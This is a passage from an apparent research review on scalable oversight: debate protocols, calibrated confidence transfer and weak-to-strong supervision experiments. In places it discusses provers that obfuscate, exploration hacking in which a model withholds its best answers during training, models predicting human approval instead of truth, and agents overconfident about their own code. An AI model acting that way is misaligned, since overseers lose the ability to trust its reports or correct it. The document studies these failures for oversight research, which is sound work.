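| 60% for the claim, 100% for each supporting study | 0.0375 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1375 |
| 60% for the claim, 90% for each supporting study | 0.0375 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1375 |

The estimator saves 0.025 on the opening payment by giving the true claim only 60%, but it loses 0.1 later. If its probabilities for the studies are accurate, they are inconsistent with the 60%. If it lowers them to match, a human exposes the error by judging one study.

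### What the theorems guarantee

The main result, Theorem 6.1, has two parts. Completeness concerns a prover that can answer the question and every subclaim correctly and has a ρ-stable way to split the claim. By answering honestly, it earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever the estimator does. Soundness concerns any prover at all, including one that obfuscates. For each prover there is an estimator that limits its average reward over the distribution of questions:

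$$\mathbb{E}[\text{prover's reward}]\le\frac{P(\text{prover's answer is right})}{\rho^{d+1}}+\eta$$

The margin η can be as small as anyone likes, but a smaller margin takes a larger estimator. For inputs of length n, the estimator is a circuit of size

$$O\!\left(\frac{q\,2^{3q}\,n\,d^2}{\eta^2}\right)$$

whose gates can call the prover itself. The factor 2^(3q) arises because the estimator has to represent a probability for every combination of outcomes of the q subclaims. With 12 subclaims it is already about 69 billion, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat q as a small constant.

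The soundness proof builds the estimator by much the same audit-and-correct method as multicalibration. It starts by giving all 2^q combinations of outcomes equal probability, then makes a correction whenever some test that uses the prover distinguishes the simulated outcomes from the real ones by a margin of at least δ. Only about 2^q/δ² corrections are possible. The prover's reward at each level is one of these tests, so once no test succeeds, the prover can earn only a small multiple of δ per level. The rest of its reward is the opening payment, which is larger the more often the prover is right.

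But nobody can run this procedure, because each correction requires the true answers to the subclaims, and an overseer who had them would not need a debate. The theorem shows that a good estimator of moderate size exists, but training still has to find one.

Theorem 6.2 describes successful training as a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the prover commits to a strategy, the estimator plays its best reply, and the prover could not do noticeably better by committing to another strategy. If the prover is wrong on a fraction γ of questions, soundness limits its reward to (1 − γ)/ρ^(d+1), plus a small margin. An honest prover could receive a reward of about (1 − 2ε)/ρ^(d+1), where 2ε allows for questions it cannot answer or split in a stable way. The difference between these amounts cannot exceed the theorem's margins, which total less than 3ε/ρ^(d+1), so γ is less than 5ε. If ε is 1%, the prover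 answers more than 95% of the questions correctly.

### What the correction of July 2026 changed

The paper's original version, from June 2025, defined stability differently. It required the error in a claim to be less than half the largest error in its subclaims, but it considered only estimators whose error on each subclaim was small whatever had happened to the earlier ones. Many independent pieces of evidence combined by majority vote would meet that condition.

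Suppose all 12 studies support the claim. If each has at most a 10% chance of being wrong whatever the others show, the chance that six or more are wrong is only about 0.05%. But an estimator could assign a 20% chance to half of the studies being wrong together, with either half equally likely to be the bad one. Each study would still have a 10% chance of being wrong, so the prover could show an error of only ten points on any study, yet the estimator's probability for the main claim would be off by 20 points. The old condition doesn't cover this estimator, because if one study in a half is wrong, the others in that half must be wrong too.

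The corrected condition, ρ-stability, compares the overall probability of each subclaim with the truth and allows the errors to be linked in any way. As a result, errors can grow as they pass from subclaims to the claims that depend on them, and even 12 unanimous studies have a ρ of 2 under majority vote. The correction also increased the exponential factor in the estimator's size from 2^(2q) to 2^(3q) and lowered the guaranteed share of correct answers from 1 − 4ε to 1 − 5ε.

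### Safe without stability, but not useful

Soundness doesn't require stability, so a dishonest prover can't gain by splitting a claim in an unstable way. But an honest prover whose only argument is unstable can earn very little. Suppose the rewards are set for ρ = 4, with one level of splitting, and the prover presents a correct proof with 100 steps. A dishonest estimator can give the theorem 0% and say that exactly one step is wrong, with each equally likely. These probabilities are consistent, so the prover earns nothing until a person confirms that one step is right, and then it earns 0.01. With a truthful estimator, it would have earned 0.0625. A prover defending a false theorem with an obfuscated proof would earn about zero, so training would hardly favour the correct proof.

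Setting ρ to 100 would restore the incentive to be honest, but with five levels of splitting the opening reward would then be one part in a trillion, compared with one part in 4,096 for ρ = 4. Nobody could train a model on a signal that weak. The protocol therefore doesn't distinguish a delicate correct argument from an obfuscated one, and gives little reward to either.

This is a serious restriction for an overseer judging fifty-page research arguments, since one bad step can ruin a proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring computer-checked proofs for the mathematical parts and using debate for claims that rest on noisy evidence. They compare stability to a standard check in reviews of scientific studies, where reviewers drop each study in turn to see whether the conclusion changes. A conclusion that depends on a single study deserves suspicion anyway, so the restriction is easier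 to accept for empirical questions.

### What has to carry over to unchecked claims

The transfer theorem concerns confidence that is calibrated on one set of tasks and applied to another. Prover-estimator debate trains on the questions that people can't check, so those questions can be both source and target. Reliability has to carry over from the small steps that people judge to the large claims those steps support, and it does so through the agreed rules for combining subclaims.

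This avoids the lack of overlap that makes the move from short programs to research arguments uncertain. But the resulting probabilities are weaker than calibrated ones, because they only have to withstand tests that the prover can carry out. The 1% chance that an interval contains a factor of x is reasonable for two debaters who can't factor x, but useless to anyone who can. The probabilities also only have to withstand those tests on average over the training questions, so the theorem gives little protection on rare kinds of question and none if the mix of questions changes after training.

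The guarantee also assumes that people judge the final steps correctly. If they keep making the same mistake, the estimator will learn to predict it, like a model calibrated to a fallible checker's verdicts.

The remaining assumption is that training reaches the equilibrium. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) notes that very little earlier work analyses learning in debate. The two closest papers it cites treat debate as a repeated game with fixed payoffs, and show that if the debaters have a procedure that solves the necessary optimisation problems, their average play approaches an equilibrium. Training a large language model carries no such guarantee.

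Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose using the prover's average reward to tell whether training has worked, since a prover that is often wrong should receive less than a known amount. This check works only if the estimator is good. In the 12-study example, a poor estimator more than doubled the prover's reward, from 0.0625 to 0.1375, and it could also raise the reward of a prover that is often wrong.

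### The same questions without probabilities

A later protocol by Li and colleagues, including Brown-Cohen, suggests that the probabilities may not be needed. The prover splits a claim into subclaims and states outright which are true. The other AI then calculates how sensitive the claim is to errors in those statements. If the sensitivity is above an agreed threshold ρ, the prover loses at once. Otherwise, the other AI picks a subclaim at random, favoring those that matter more, and the debate continues on that subclaim until a person judges a single step.

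If the prover says that eight of 12 studies support a false claim, at least two of those eight don't actually support it, so picking one of the eight at random finds an error at least a quarter of the time. With five levels like this, a single debate has at least a 1/4⁵, or one in 1,024, chance of exposing the prover. About 4,700 debates give a 99% chance of catching it, whereas checking every step at the bottom of the tree would take 12⁵, or 248,832, human judgements.

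This protocol handles the same class of problems as the older one and has stronger guarantees. The guarantees apply to each individual question, whereas the older protocol's soundness applies only on average. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy, whatever the other does. The AI that picks the subclaims needs to know only the argument's structure, not which subclaims are true. So for questions with stable arguments, an overseer who just wants right answers has little reason to depend on an estimator's probabilities.

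Li and colleagues also show that no protocol can do much better under the usual assumptions. If the debaters can question a human judge but can't analyse how the judge arrives at the answers, finding an error in an argument with sensitivity ρ at every level takes on the order of ρ^d judgements. The need for stability therefore seems to be more a limit on this kind of debate than a weakness of one protocol. They think getting past it would require a way to relax the assumption about human judgement.

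### An attempt to train it

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tested the 2025 version of prover-estimator debate on small language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The models debated multiple-choice questions about passages several thousand words long, and a stronger model stood in for the human judge. Guan and Hou trained the estimator on labelled subclaims after every batch of debates and the prover with reinforcement learning after every fifth batch.

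The estimator's calibration did not reliably improve. In the main experiment, its accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. The prover hardly changed from its starting model. In a sample debate from a model with 3 billion parameters, the subclaims drifted from the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities close to 50% throughout, even though it had access to the passage.

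Guan and Hou conclude that ordinary training can't turn the theory's incentives into learned behavior, and that the failure is not just a matter of scale. Their experiment doesn't establish the second point. The largest model took four days to train for 120 rounds, the debates were shallow, and they list model size among the likely causes. They also didn't test for obfuscation. Still, an estimator that can't judge subclaims about a passage it has just read falls far short of the one in the theorem. The experiment also gave the estimator labels for those subclaims, which an overseer wouldn't have for uncheckable questions.

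### Open problems

UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda, lists several gaps in the theory. The existence proof for the estimator relies on an exponential-time algorithm. The institute suspects that this is unavoidable in general and asks for natural assumptions under which a fast version would exist. The prover also has to estimate probabilities accurately to know which subclaim to pursue, and the estimator needs more computing power than the prover. Finally, the protocol does not include counterarguments, which were part of the original idea of debate.

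The institute asks whether an estimator could block questions that exploit systematic human errors. It also wants protocols that handle exploration hacking, in which a model withholds its best answers during training so that training cannot reinforce them.

The agenda still refers to the uncorrected theorem in places. One of its questions is whether the original definition of stability is the right one, and ρ-stability is now one answer. It attributes an exponential factor in q to the old definition, but the corrected theorem has a larger one. Another of its questions is which kinds of independent evidence would make an argument stable in the old sense. That question no longer serves its original purpose, but anyone who counts studies still needs to know whether they are independent.

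UK AISI also asks for a definition of honesty that is weaker than correctness. The current theorems guarantee nothing about questions the prover cannot answer, and on those questions an overseer would at least want the model's real best guess.

Outcome indistinguishability comes up again in a problem about Bayesian oversight, where an AI would report the probability of a claim given all the evidence. Calculating that probability exactly can take exponential time, even for networks of modest size. UK AISI therefore suggests the more realistic aim of producing probabilities that a limited class of tests cannot distinguish from the exact ones. A more capable AI system might exploit the remaining errors, so the class would have to include every test that system can compute to protect against it.

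## Experiments that move language-model confidence to new tasks

Researchers can test transfer directly by training or adjusting a language model's confidence on one kind of task, then measuring its calibration on another. They have the answers to the second kind too, but use it as a stand-in for tasks an overseer can't check. In most of these experiments, training also improves calibration on the new tasks, but calibration error is much larger there than on the training tasks and tends to be largest where the model is least accurate.

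### Ways to get a number

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), so on a multiple-choice question its probability for the token "B" can serve as its confidence in answer B. Researchers can also show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and use the probability of the token "True", or they can simply ask for a percentage. They can also train a separate predictor on answers that people have already marked, using the text or the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing the text). Another option is to ask the same question repeatedly and measure agreement. If seven of ten attempts give the same answer, the confidence in that answer is 70%.

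*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six models before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The models were tested on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Tuning and the chat format together raised accuracy by about five points. They also raised the expected calibration error (ECE) of the token probabilities, which measures the average gap between confidence and accuracy, by 16 points.

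The same researchers presented identical answers either as the model's own or as the user's. When asked for a percentage, the models were on average 18 points more confident in answers that appeared to be their own. Attributing an answer to the user therefore reduces overconfidence without any labels. But the researchers asked about all four options for every question, and three are wrong, so almost anything that lowers confidence would have improved the calibration score.

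A method can also work on one test and fail on another. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) asked five small models whether their own answers were true and compared this measure of confidence with the average token probability of each answer. The main measure of performance was AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. For one 7-billion-parameter model, self-checking raised AUROC from 0.56 to 0.89 on difficult science questions, but only from 0.59 to 0.67 on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. For the smallest model, it lowered AUROC on TruthfulQA from 0.56 to 0.36, so wrong answers usually got more confidence than right ones.

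Work on transfer goes back to 2022, when Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict whether they would know the answer to a question (*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*). The predictions partly carried over to new kinds of question but were less well calibrated there. In the same year, Lin, Hilton and Evans trained GPT-3 to state its confidence on arithmetic problems and found it moderately calibrated on other types of arithmetic (*Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*). In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues showed that a thousand graded answers were enough to train a confidence predictor that outperformed simpler methods.

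### A reward for calibrated confidence

Developers now train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The model makes many attempts, and training reinforces the ones that earn a reward. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a wild guess costs nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a penalty for miscalibration and called the method RLCR. If the model states confidence q, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

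$$R=y-(q-y)^2$$

An error stated with 100% confidence earns −1, while an error stated with 0% confidence earns 0. If an answer has a chance p of being right, its average reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R]=p-p(1-q)^2-(1-p)q^2=p^2-(q-p)^2$$

The model does best by stating q = p. It then earns p², so more accurate answers still pay more.

This matters because a model could otherwise score higher by giving answers that are certain to be wrong, since it can easily state the right confidence for them. A logarithmic penalty, another standard choice, would have this effect. An answer with a 50% chance of being right would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average even with perfectly calibrated confidence, while a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence would score 0.

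Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. They then tested it on six other question sets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. ECE is in percentage points.

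| Method | ECE, HotpotQA | ECE, other tasks | AUROC, HotpotQA | AUROC, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53 | 40 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Usual reward | 37 | 46 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Usual reward, plus a second model trained to give confidence | 7 | 24 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 3 | 21 | 0.69 | 0.68 |

RLCR separated right answers from wrong ones about as well on the new tasks as on HotpotQA, but its calibration error was seven times as large. Much of the transfer failure was therefore in the level of confidence. Rescaling the confidence, as with the Timid model in the first section, would recover most of the benefit but requires some labels from the new tasks.

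RLCR lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by less than a point. Training with the usual reward, which scores only correctness, left the model worse calibrated on the new tasks than it had been before training, so such training is a poor basis for trusting a model's confidence on other tasks.

### Larger errors on harder tests

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) later tested RLCR more widely in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. They trained a newer model with 8 billion parameters on about 37,000 mathematics problems, then tested it on eight sets of mathematics problems and eight sets of other questions. The table shows nine of the sixteen sets, ordered by the accuracy of the RLCR-trained model. The last column adds CalibSFT, the researchers' own method.

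| Test | Accuracy with RLCR | ECE with RLCR | ECE with CalibSFT, then RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 91% | 7.5 | 3.9 |
| HotpotQA | 66% | 19.8 | 10.9 |
| TriviaQA | 55% | 23.3 | 10.7 |
| MinervaMath | 52% | 23.1 | 12.0 |
| MuSiQue | 48% | 15.4 | 6.1 |
| LiveBench reasoning | 32% | 29.1 | 7.8 |
| WebQuestions | 25% | 56.1 | 36.3 |
| NQOpen | 23% | 52.4 | 30.9 |
| PopQA | 21% | 47.9 | 32.2 |

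On MATH-500, the model trained with RLCR was somewhat underconfident. On MinervaMath, its accuracy was 39 points lower but its average confidence was less than 10 points lower, which left its confidence 23.0 points above its accuracy. Both are mathematics tests, so an increase in difficulty was enough to make the model overconfident even within the subject it had trained on. On NQOpen, a set of factual questions, its average confidence was 52.4 points above its accuracy.

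Some of the gap on NQOpen may come from the marking. Wang and colleagues accepted an answer only if its text matched a listed one, after removing differences such as punctuation, and they marked WebQuestions in a similarly strict way. A correct answer in different words would count as an error. Strict marking seems unlikely to account for 50 points, but it can make justified confidence look excessive.

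Wang and colleagues trace the problem to the confidence values that a model uses before reinforcement learning begins. In the three models they examined, fewer than 5% of answers had a confidence below 50%, and wrong answers got high confidence too. Reinforcement learning can only reward confidence values that the model produces. Training used groups of eight attempts, and if each answer had a 5% chance of low confidence, about two thirds of the groups would contain no low-confidence answer. The researchers also prove that training changes the probability of a given confidence value in proportion to how often the model already uses it, so rare values stay rare.

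CalibSFT first adds a stage of ordinary supervised training. The model makes 50 attempts at each problem, and the target confidence for each attempt is halfway between the share of attempts that succeeded and that attempt's own score, which is 100% if right and 0% if wrong. If 20 of the 50 are right, the targets are 70% for the right ones and 20% for the wrong ones, and the average over all 50 is 40%. The training set contains equal numbers of examples at each target value, so the model is trained on the whole confidence scale.

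This stage reduced RLCR's average ECE on the eight non-mathematical tests from 31 points to 18. Some of the gain came from lower confidence in general. With a different calibration reward, CalibSFT raised ECE from 2.3 points to 13.6 on DROP, a reading test on which the model was right more than 80% of the time. But confidence also followed difficulty more closely. With RLCR, the correlation between average confidence and accuracy across the eight tests rose from 0.51 to 0.73. The error on NQOpen was still 31 points, which would badly mislead an overseer.

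### Equal calibration on checked tasks, unequal transfer

Two methods can look equally good on the checked tasks and behave very differently on other tasks, as an experiment in *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) shows. The paper's method has the model state its confidence twice. Before reasoning, the model states the chance that it will solve the problem, and training compares this with the share of its attempts that succeed. After answering, it states the chance that this particular answer is right, and training compares that with whether the answer is correct.

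Finlay and colleagues trained two models, with 7 and 30 billion parameters, on 30,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers, then tested the models on GPQA (difficult science questions), TriviaQA and SimpleQA (obscure facts). As a control, they trained versions with the two targets swapped. They also trained simplified versions of earlier methods, including one in which the model states its confidence only before reasoning. The table gives the ECE in points.

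| Model size | Method | Mathematics | GPQA | TriviaQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | RLCR | 9.2 | 14.9 | 16.1 | 54.6 |
| 7 billion | Swapped targets | 2.4 | 12.3 | 12.8 | 52.9 |
| 7 billion | CALIBER | 2.8 | 9.3 | 8.2 | 29.6 |
| 30 billion | RLCR | 2.9 | 13.0 | 14.4 | 43.7 |
| 30 billion | Confidence before reasoning only | 2.3 | 19.0 | 18.3 | 75.6 |
| 30 billion | CALIBER | 2.2 | 2.5 | 11.1 | 39.9 |

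An overseer who could check only the mathematics would have slightly preferred the swapped version of the smaller model, whose error on SimpleQA was 23 points higher than CALIBER's. For the larger model, asking for confidence only before reasoning looked almost exactly as good as CALIBER on mathematics, but the AUROC there was 0.51, so the model's confidence hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Like the Constant model of the first section, it seems to have given nearly every answer a confidence of about 80% on both tasks. That was close to its accuracy on mathematics, but it was right only 5% of the time on SimpleQA.

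The GPQA result is the best evidence here that good calibration can carry over from mathematics to another subject. The larger model's calibration error hardly changed, although its accuracy fell from 82% to 58%. Good calibration did not carry over to SimpleQA. All the trained models were right about 5% of the time, so a model that gave every answer 5% confidence would have been almost perfectly calibrated, but CALIBER's calibration error was 30 to 40 points. At the larger size, a simplified version of another method did slightly better than CALIBER, with an error of 37 points.

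### The hard-easy effect

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in eleven language models released in 2024 and 2025. Across five existing tests and one new one, the models' average confidence was 88% and their accuracy 79%. They were overconfident on logic problems from the American law school admission test and in detecting false answers, but underconfident on school-level science and reading questions.

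Tests differ in many ways besides difficulty, so the researchers designed LifeEval to vary difficulty while changing little else. The prompt gives the model a person's sex and an age the person has reached. The model then predicts the age at death and gives a probability that the prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables provide the real probability.

| Margin allowed | Average confidence | Real probability |
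|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% |

Confidence moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as it should have. The five reasoning models were much better calibrated than the six ordinary chat models, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 4 points against 15. For every ten points of added difficulty, overconfidence rose by about 1.7 points in the reasoning models and 7.3 points in the others. How much overconfidence grows with difficulty therefore varies between language models, at least on a task as simple as this.

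Part of the hard-easy effect can be a statistical artefact called regression to the mean, and even a perfectly calibrated model can show the effect. Suppose a model is 90% accurate on easy tasks and 50% accurate on hard ones, and half of all tasks are easy. The model can't observe difficulty directly, but it has a clue that is right three times in four. Its accuracy is 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 50% = 80% on tasks that seem easy, and 60% on tasks that seem hard. The model gives these figures as its confidence, so it is calibrated.

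| Real difficulty | Accuracy | Seem easy (80% confidence) | Seem hard (60% confidence) | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 75% of tasks | 25% of tasks | 75% |
| Hard | 50% | 25% of tasks | 75% of tasks | 65% |

Sorting the tasks by real difficulty makes the model look 15 points underconfident on the easy ones and 15 points overconfident on the hard ones, even though it could not have done better with the clue it had. A test of only questions that a model got wrong would produce the same illusion in an extreme form, because accuracy would be zero whatever the model's confidence.

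The effect can do harm even if it is a statistical artefact of regression. If the unchecked tasks are all hard, answers marked 80% will be right half the time, and the overseer will be misled just as badly whatever the cause. This is the concept shift described earlier. Regression also explains only part of the LifeEval result, because the question stated the margin and the models did not have to guess how difficult it was.

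### Coding agents that judge their own work

Confidence can be unreliable even on checkable work when the task is long. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three AI coding agents 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems that typically require changes to several files. Another agent running the same model then estimated the chance that the finished change was correct. This agent could read the code but not run the tests.

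| Model | Average estimate | Actual success | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

Gemini succeeded on only 22 of the 100 tasks. The standard error of that success rate is about four percentage points, so chance can't explain a gap of 55 points. But the sample is too small for finer comparisons. For all three models, estimates made before any code existed separated successes from failures slightly better than estimates made afterwards, though none of these differences was statistically significant. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the size of the gap may have changed.

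Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs lowered the ECE by 12 or 13 points for each model. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it did so by reducing confidence in good and bad changes almost equally. Platt scaling, which refits the confidence to known outcomes, cut the ECE from 42 points to 1. However, it requires those outcomes and leaves the order of the estimates unchanged. Because the AUROC is 0.58, the refitted estimates can differ little from the average success rate.

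An overseer could not have relied on agreement between the models as evidence of success either. When the three models estimated their chances before starting, their estimates fell on the same side of 50% for 87 of the 100 tasks, but they were right in only 13% of those cases.

### Signals inside the model

If a model's stated confidence is unreliable, its activations may contain a better signal of its accuracy. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for one using linear probes, which make predictions from a weighted sum of the activations. In one 7-billion-parameter model, a probe's output had a correlation of 0.80 with how often the model answered a question correctly over 50 attempts. A second probe predicted the confidence the model would state. The two probes' weights were almost unrelated, which suggests that the model computes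 information about its accuracy that its stated confidence does not reflect.

Miao and Ungar also found a pattern of activations linked to high stated confidence on mathematics problems, and added it to or subtracted it from the model's activations on other tests. In one model, this varied average stated confidence on MMLU from 4% to 76%. The method of raising and lowering stated confidence therefore carried over to new subjects. The result doesn't show that the signal about accuracy also carries over, and an overseer would need that signal to know whether to raise or lower the model's confidence.

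Damani and colleagues tested a linear probe on new tasks, using the final layer of their model trained with the usual reward. The probe's ECE rose from 10 points on HotpotQA, its training task, to 38 on the new tasks. The probe was already weak on HotpotQA, with an AUROC of 0.55, so this is poor evidence against better probes. It does show that a probe can have a low calibration error on its training task while barely distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones.

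### Multicalibration with groups made from prompts

None of these methods requires calibration within overlapping groups. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) applied that requirement to language models. Its motivating example is a model that is underconfident about the capitals of American states and overconfident about citations for theorems in functional analysis.

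The first difficulty is finding groups, because prompts don't come with attributes like those in a census table. Detommaso and colleagues converted each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then grouped prompts with similar lists. They also asked the language model yes-or-no questions about each prompt, such as whether it concerns mathematics, and made a group from each question. One prompt can belong to several of these groups.

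They then used a set of graded answers to correct the confidence, either with a regression that makes it multiaccurate or with versions of the 2017 audit-and-correct algorithm. That algorithm overfits when few answers share both a group and a confidence level. One remedy is to correct larger sets, such as all mathematics questions given 70% confidence or lower rather than only those given exactly 70%. Confidence is perfectly calibrated on all of these larger sets if and only if it is perfectly calibrated at every level. Across several question-answering datasets and models, the methods substantially improved on existing ones in both accuracy and calibration within groups.

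Groups of this kind are useful for transfer because an overseer can assign unchecked prompts to them without knowing any answers, and so can estimate how much more common each group is among the unchecked tasks than among the checked ones. If the unchecked tasks are a new mixture of the same groups, and accuracy within each group stays the same, the transfer theorem applies, but it gives no guarantee for a group that had no marked answers.

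A direct test of multicalibration would leave out whole groups of prompts. Researchers could correct the confidence on, say, 19 clusters of prompts, measure the calibration error on the twentieth, and repeat this for each cluster. If the error fell nearly as much on the omitted clusters as on the others, the predictor would have learned something general about when the model fails. If it didn't fall, the overseer would have learned only the average accuracy on each familiar kind of task. The experiments with RLCR and CALIBER come close to this design, since each new benchmark is in effect a group left out of training, and their errors ranged from 2.5 points to more than 50. But they don't test multicalibration, because neither method imposes it.

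### The limits of tests with an answer key

Every target task in these experiments had an answer that somebody already knew or a test that a computer could run, so the experiments leave out much of what makes a task uncheckable. GPQA questions are difficult, but each has one correct option out of four, whereas a fifty-page research argument can fail at any of hundreds of steps, and nobody has a list of the correct ones. The results on coding agents suggest that confidence may be less reliable on long tasks than on short questions, but those tasks also came with tests.

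The trend across benchmarks doesn't give the overseer a correction to apply either. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, RLCR's error was larger on TriviaQA than on MuSiQue, although the model was more accurate on TriviaQA. A rule based on accuracy would therefore be rough at best, and the overseer doesn't know the model's accuracy on the unchecked tasks. Researchers can compare several methods on the new tasks and recommend the one that did best, but someone without those results could easily choose badly, as the swapped version of CALIBER shows.

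An answer key also records what people believe, so these tests can rarely distinguish between the two reporters that Christiano and colleagues describe, one that predicts the truth and one that predicts human approval. A model could stay perfectly calibrated when moved from mathematics to trivia and still be predicting approval on both. Telling the two reporters apart requires tasks on which the overseer is wrong and somebody else knows the answer. Researchers can create such tasks by hiding the answer key from the overseer, but they still need the key to score the result.

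## Experiments that hide the answers from the overseer

Researchers can test the overseer as well as the model by hiding the answer key until scoring. In some experiments, the overseer is simply a training signal, such as a set of labels for only the easy questions. Researchers designed most of these experiments to measure accuracy, so there is much less evidence about confidence.

### Non-experts with an unreliable assistant

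Cotra proposed the basic design in 2021 and called it sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between that of non-experts and that of experts. The non-experts try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and the experts mark the results afterwards. The aim is to find a method reliable enough for non-experts to use where no expert can mark the results.

In 2022 Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version with multiple-choice questions, using an answer key in place of the experts. Participants could question a chat model with 52 billion parameters however they liked. One group answered exam questions from MMLU, and the other had five minutes per question to answer questions about stories of around 5,000 words. The results cover four people in each group, because the researchers left out one person per group who did better unaided than the model did.

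| Who answered | Exam accuracy | Exam calibration error | Story accuracy | Story calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 6 | 49% | 17 |
| Model alone | 57% | 6 | 59% | 7 |
| People with the model | 75% | 12 | 77% | 7 |
| Weighted vote of people with the model | 78% | 18 | 86% | 11 |

(Calibration error here is the average gap over five confidence levels, each counted equally however many answers it contains.)

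The model's help made people much more accurate on both tasks. On the exam questions, it also doubled their calibration error, as their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%. On the stories, where people working alone had been underconfident, their calibration error fell with the model's help.

Combining the four participants' answers improved accuracy but made calibration worse. The vote multiplied their probabilities, which makes sense if their mistakes are independent, but all four had consulted the same model. The combined confidence reached its maximum of 99% on 84 of the 100 exam questions, and only 81% of those answers were right. About 10 of the other 16 were right, so the confidence carried some information, though far less than 99% implies.

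Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, so they had a chance to learn how much to trust the model. Their accuracy hardly improved between the first and second halves of the experiment. Still, an overseer of tasks that can't be checked would get no such feedback and might well be worse calibrated.

### Strong models trained on a weak model's labels

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the human overseer with a small model. They trained it on true labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels alone. They also trained a copy of the larger model on true labels to find out how well it could have done. The result is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

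$$\text{gap recovered}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor is 60% accurate, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 75%, the student has recovered half the gap.

Students beat their supervisors on almost every task. On 22 language benchmarks, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered more than 40% when student and supervisor were close in size, and almost nothing with the smallest supervisors. The worst results came from predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, where students usually recovered only about 10%. That task is the most like real oversight, because developers use it to train assistants.

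The students did copy some of their supervisors' errors. Suppose a supervisor is right on 70% of examples and the student agrees with it on 80%. They can agree on a right answer at most 70% of the time, so they share a mistake on at least 10% of the examples. Burns and colleagues often found agreement noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. On some tasks, the student's accuracy rose early in training and then fell as the student began to fit the supervisor's errors. Stopping when accuracy peaked would have recovered another 15 points of the gap on the language benchmarks, but finding that peak requires the true labels.

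Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones. Burns and colleagues reduced this copying further by adding a term to the training objective that strengthens the student's own predictions, even where they contradict the supervisor. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the added term raised the median share recovered on the language benchmarks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

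Their main results cover accuracy and agreement but not calibration. The extra term rewards the student for being confident, so it could easily improve accuracy while making the student overconfident.

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, did study calibration. They state a bound which, for yes-or-no questions, amounts to

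$$\mathrm{ECE}(\text{student})\le\mathrm{ECE}(\text{supervisor})+\sqrt{1-e^{-d}}$$

where d is the average KL divergence between the two models' predictions, a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ. A student that imitates a well-calibrated supervisor closely should then be well calibrated too.

In this general form, however, the bound has a counterexample. Suppose half of a set of answers are right and the supervisor gives every answer 50%, so the supervisor is perfectly calibrated. The student gives 49% to the right answers and 51% to the wrong ones. Its predictions are so close to the supervisor's that the bound allows an ECE of about 1.4 points. But every answer marked 49% is right and every answer marked 51% is wrong, so the student's ECE is 51 points. Wide confidence bins would hide this error by putting 49% and 51% together. Close imitation therefore doesn't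 guarantee calibration, although anyone with labels could repair this student as easily as the Timid model in the first section.

Yao and colleagues trained small models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families to pick the less harmful of two replies. Better supervisors produced more accurate students, but calibration error fell and then rose again as the supervisor grew. Larger students also tended to have larger calibration errors. An overseer who chose the supervisor that produced the most accurate student could therefore get a student that was worse calibrated than one trained by a weaker supervisor.

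### Easy questions in training, hard ones in the test

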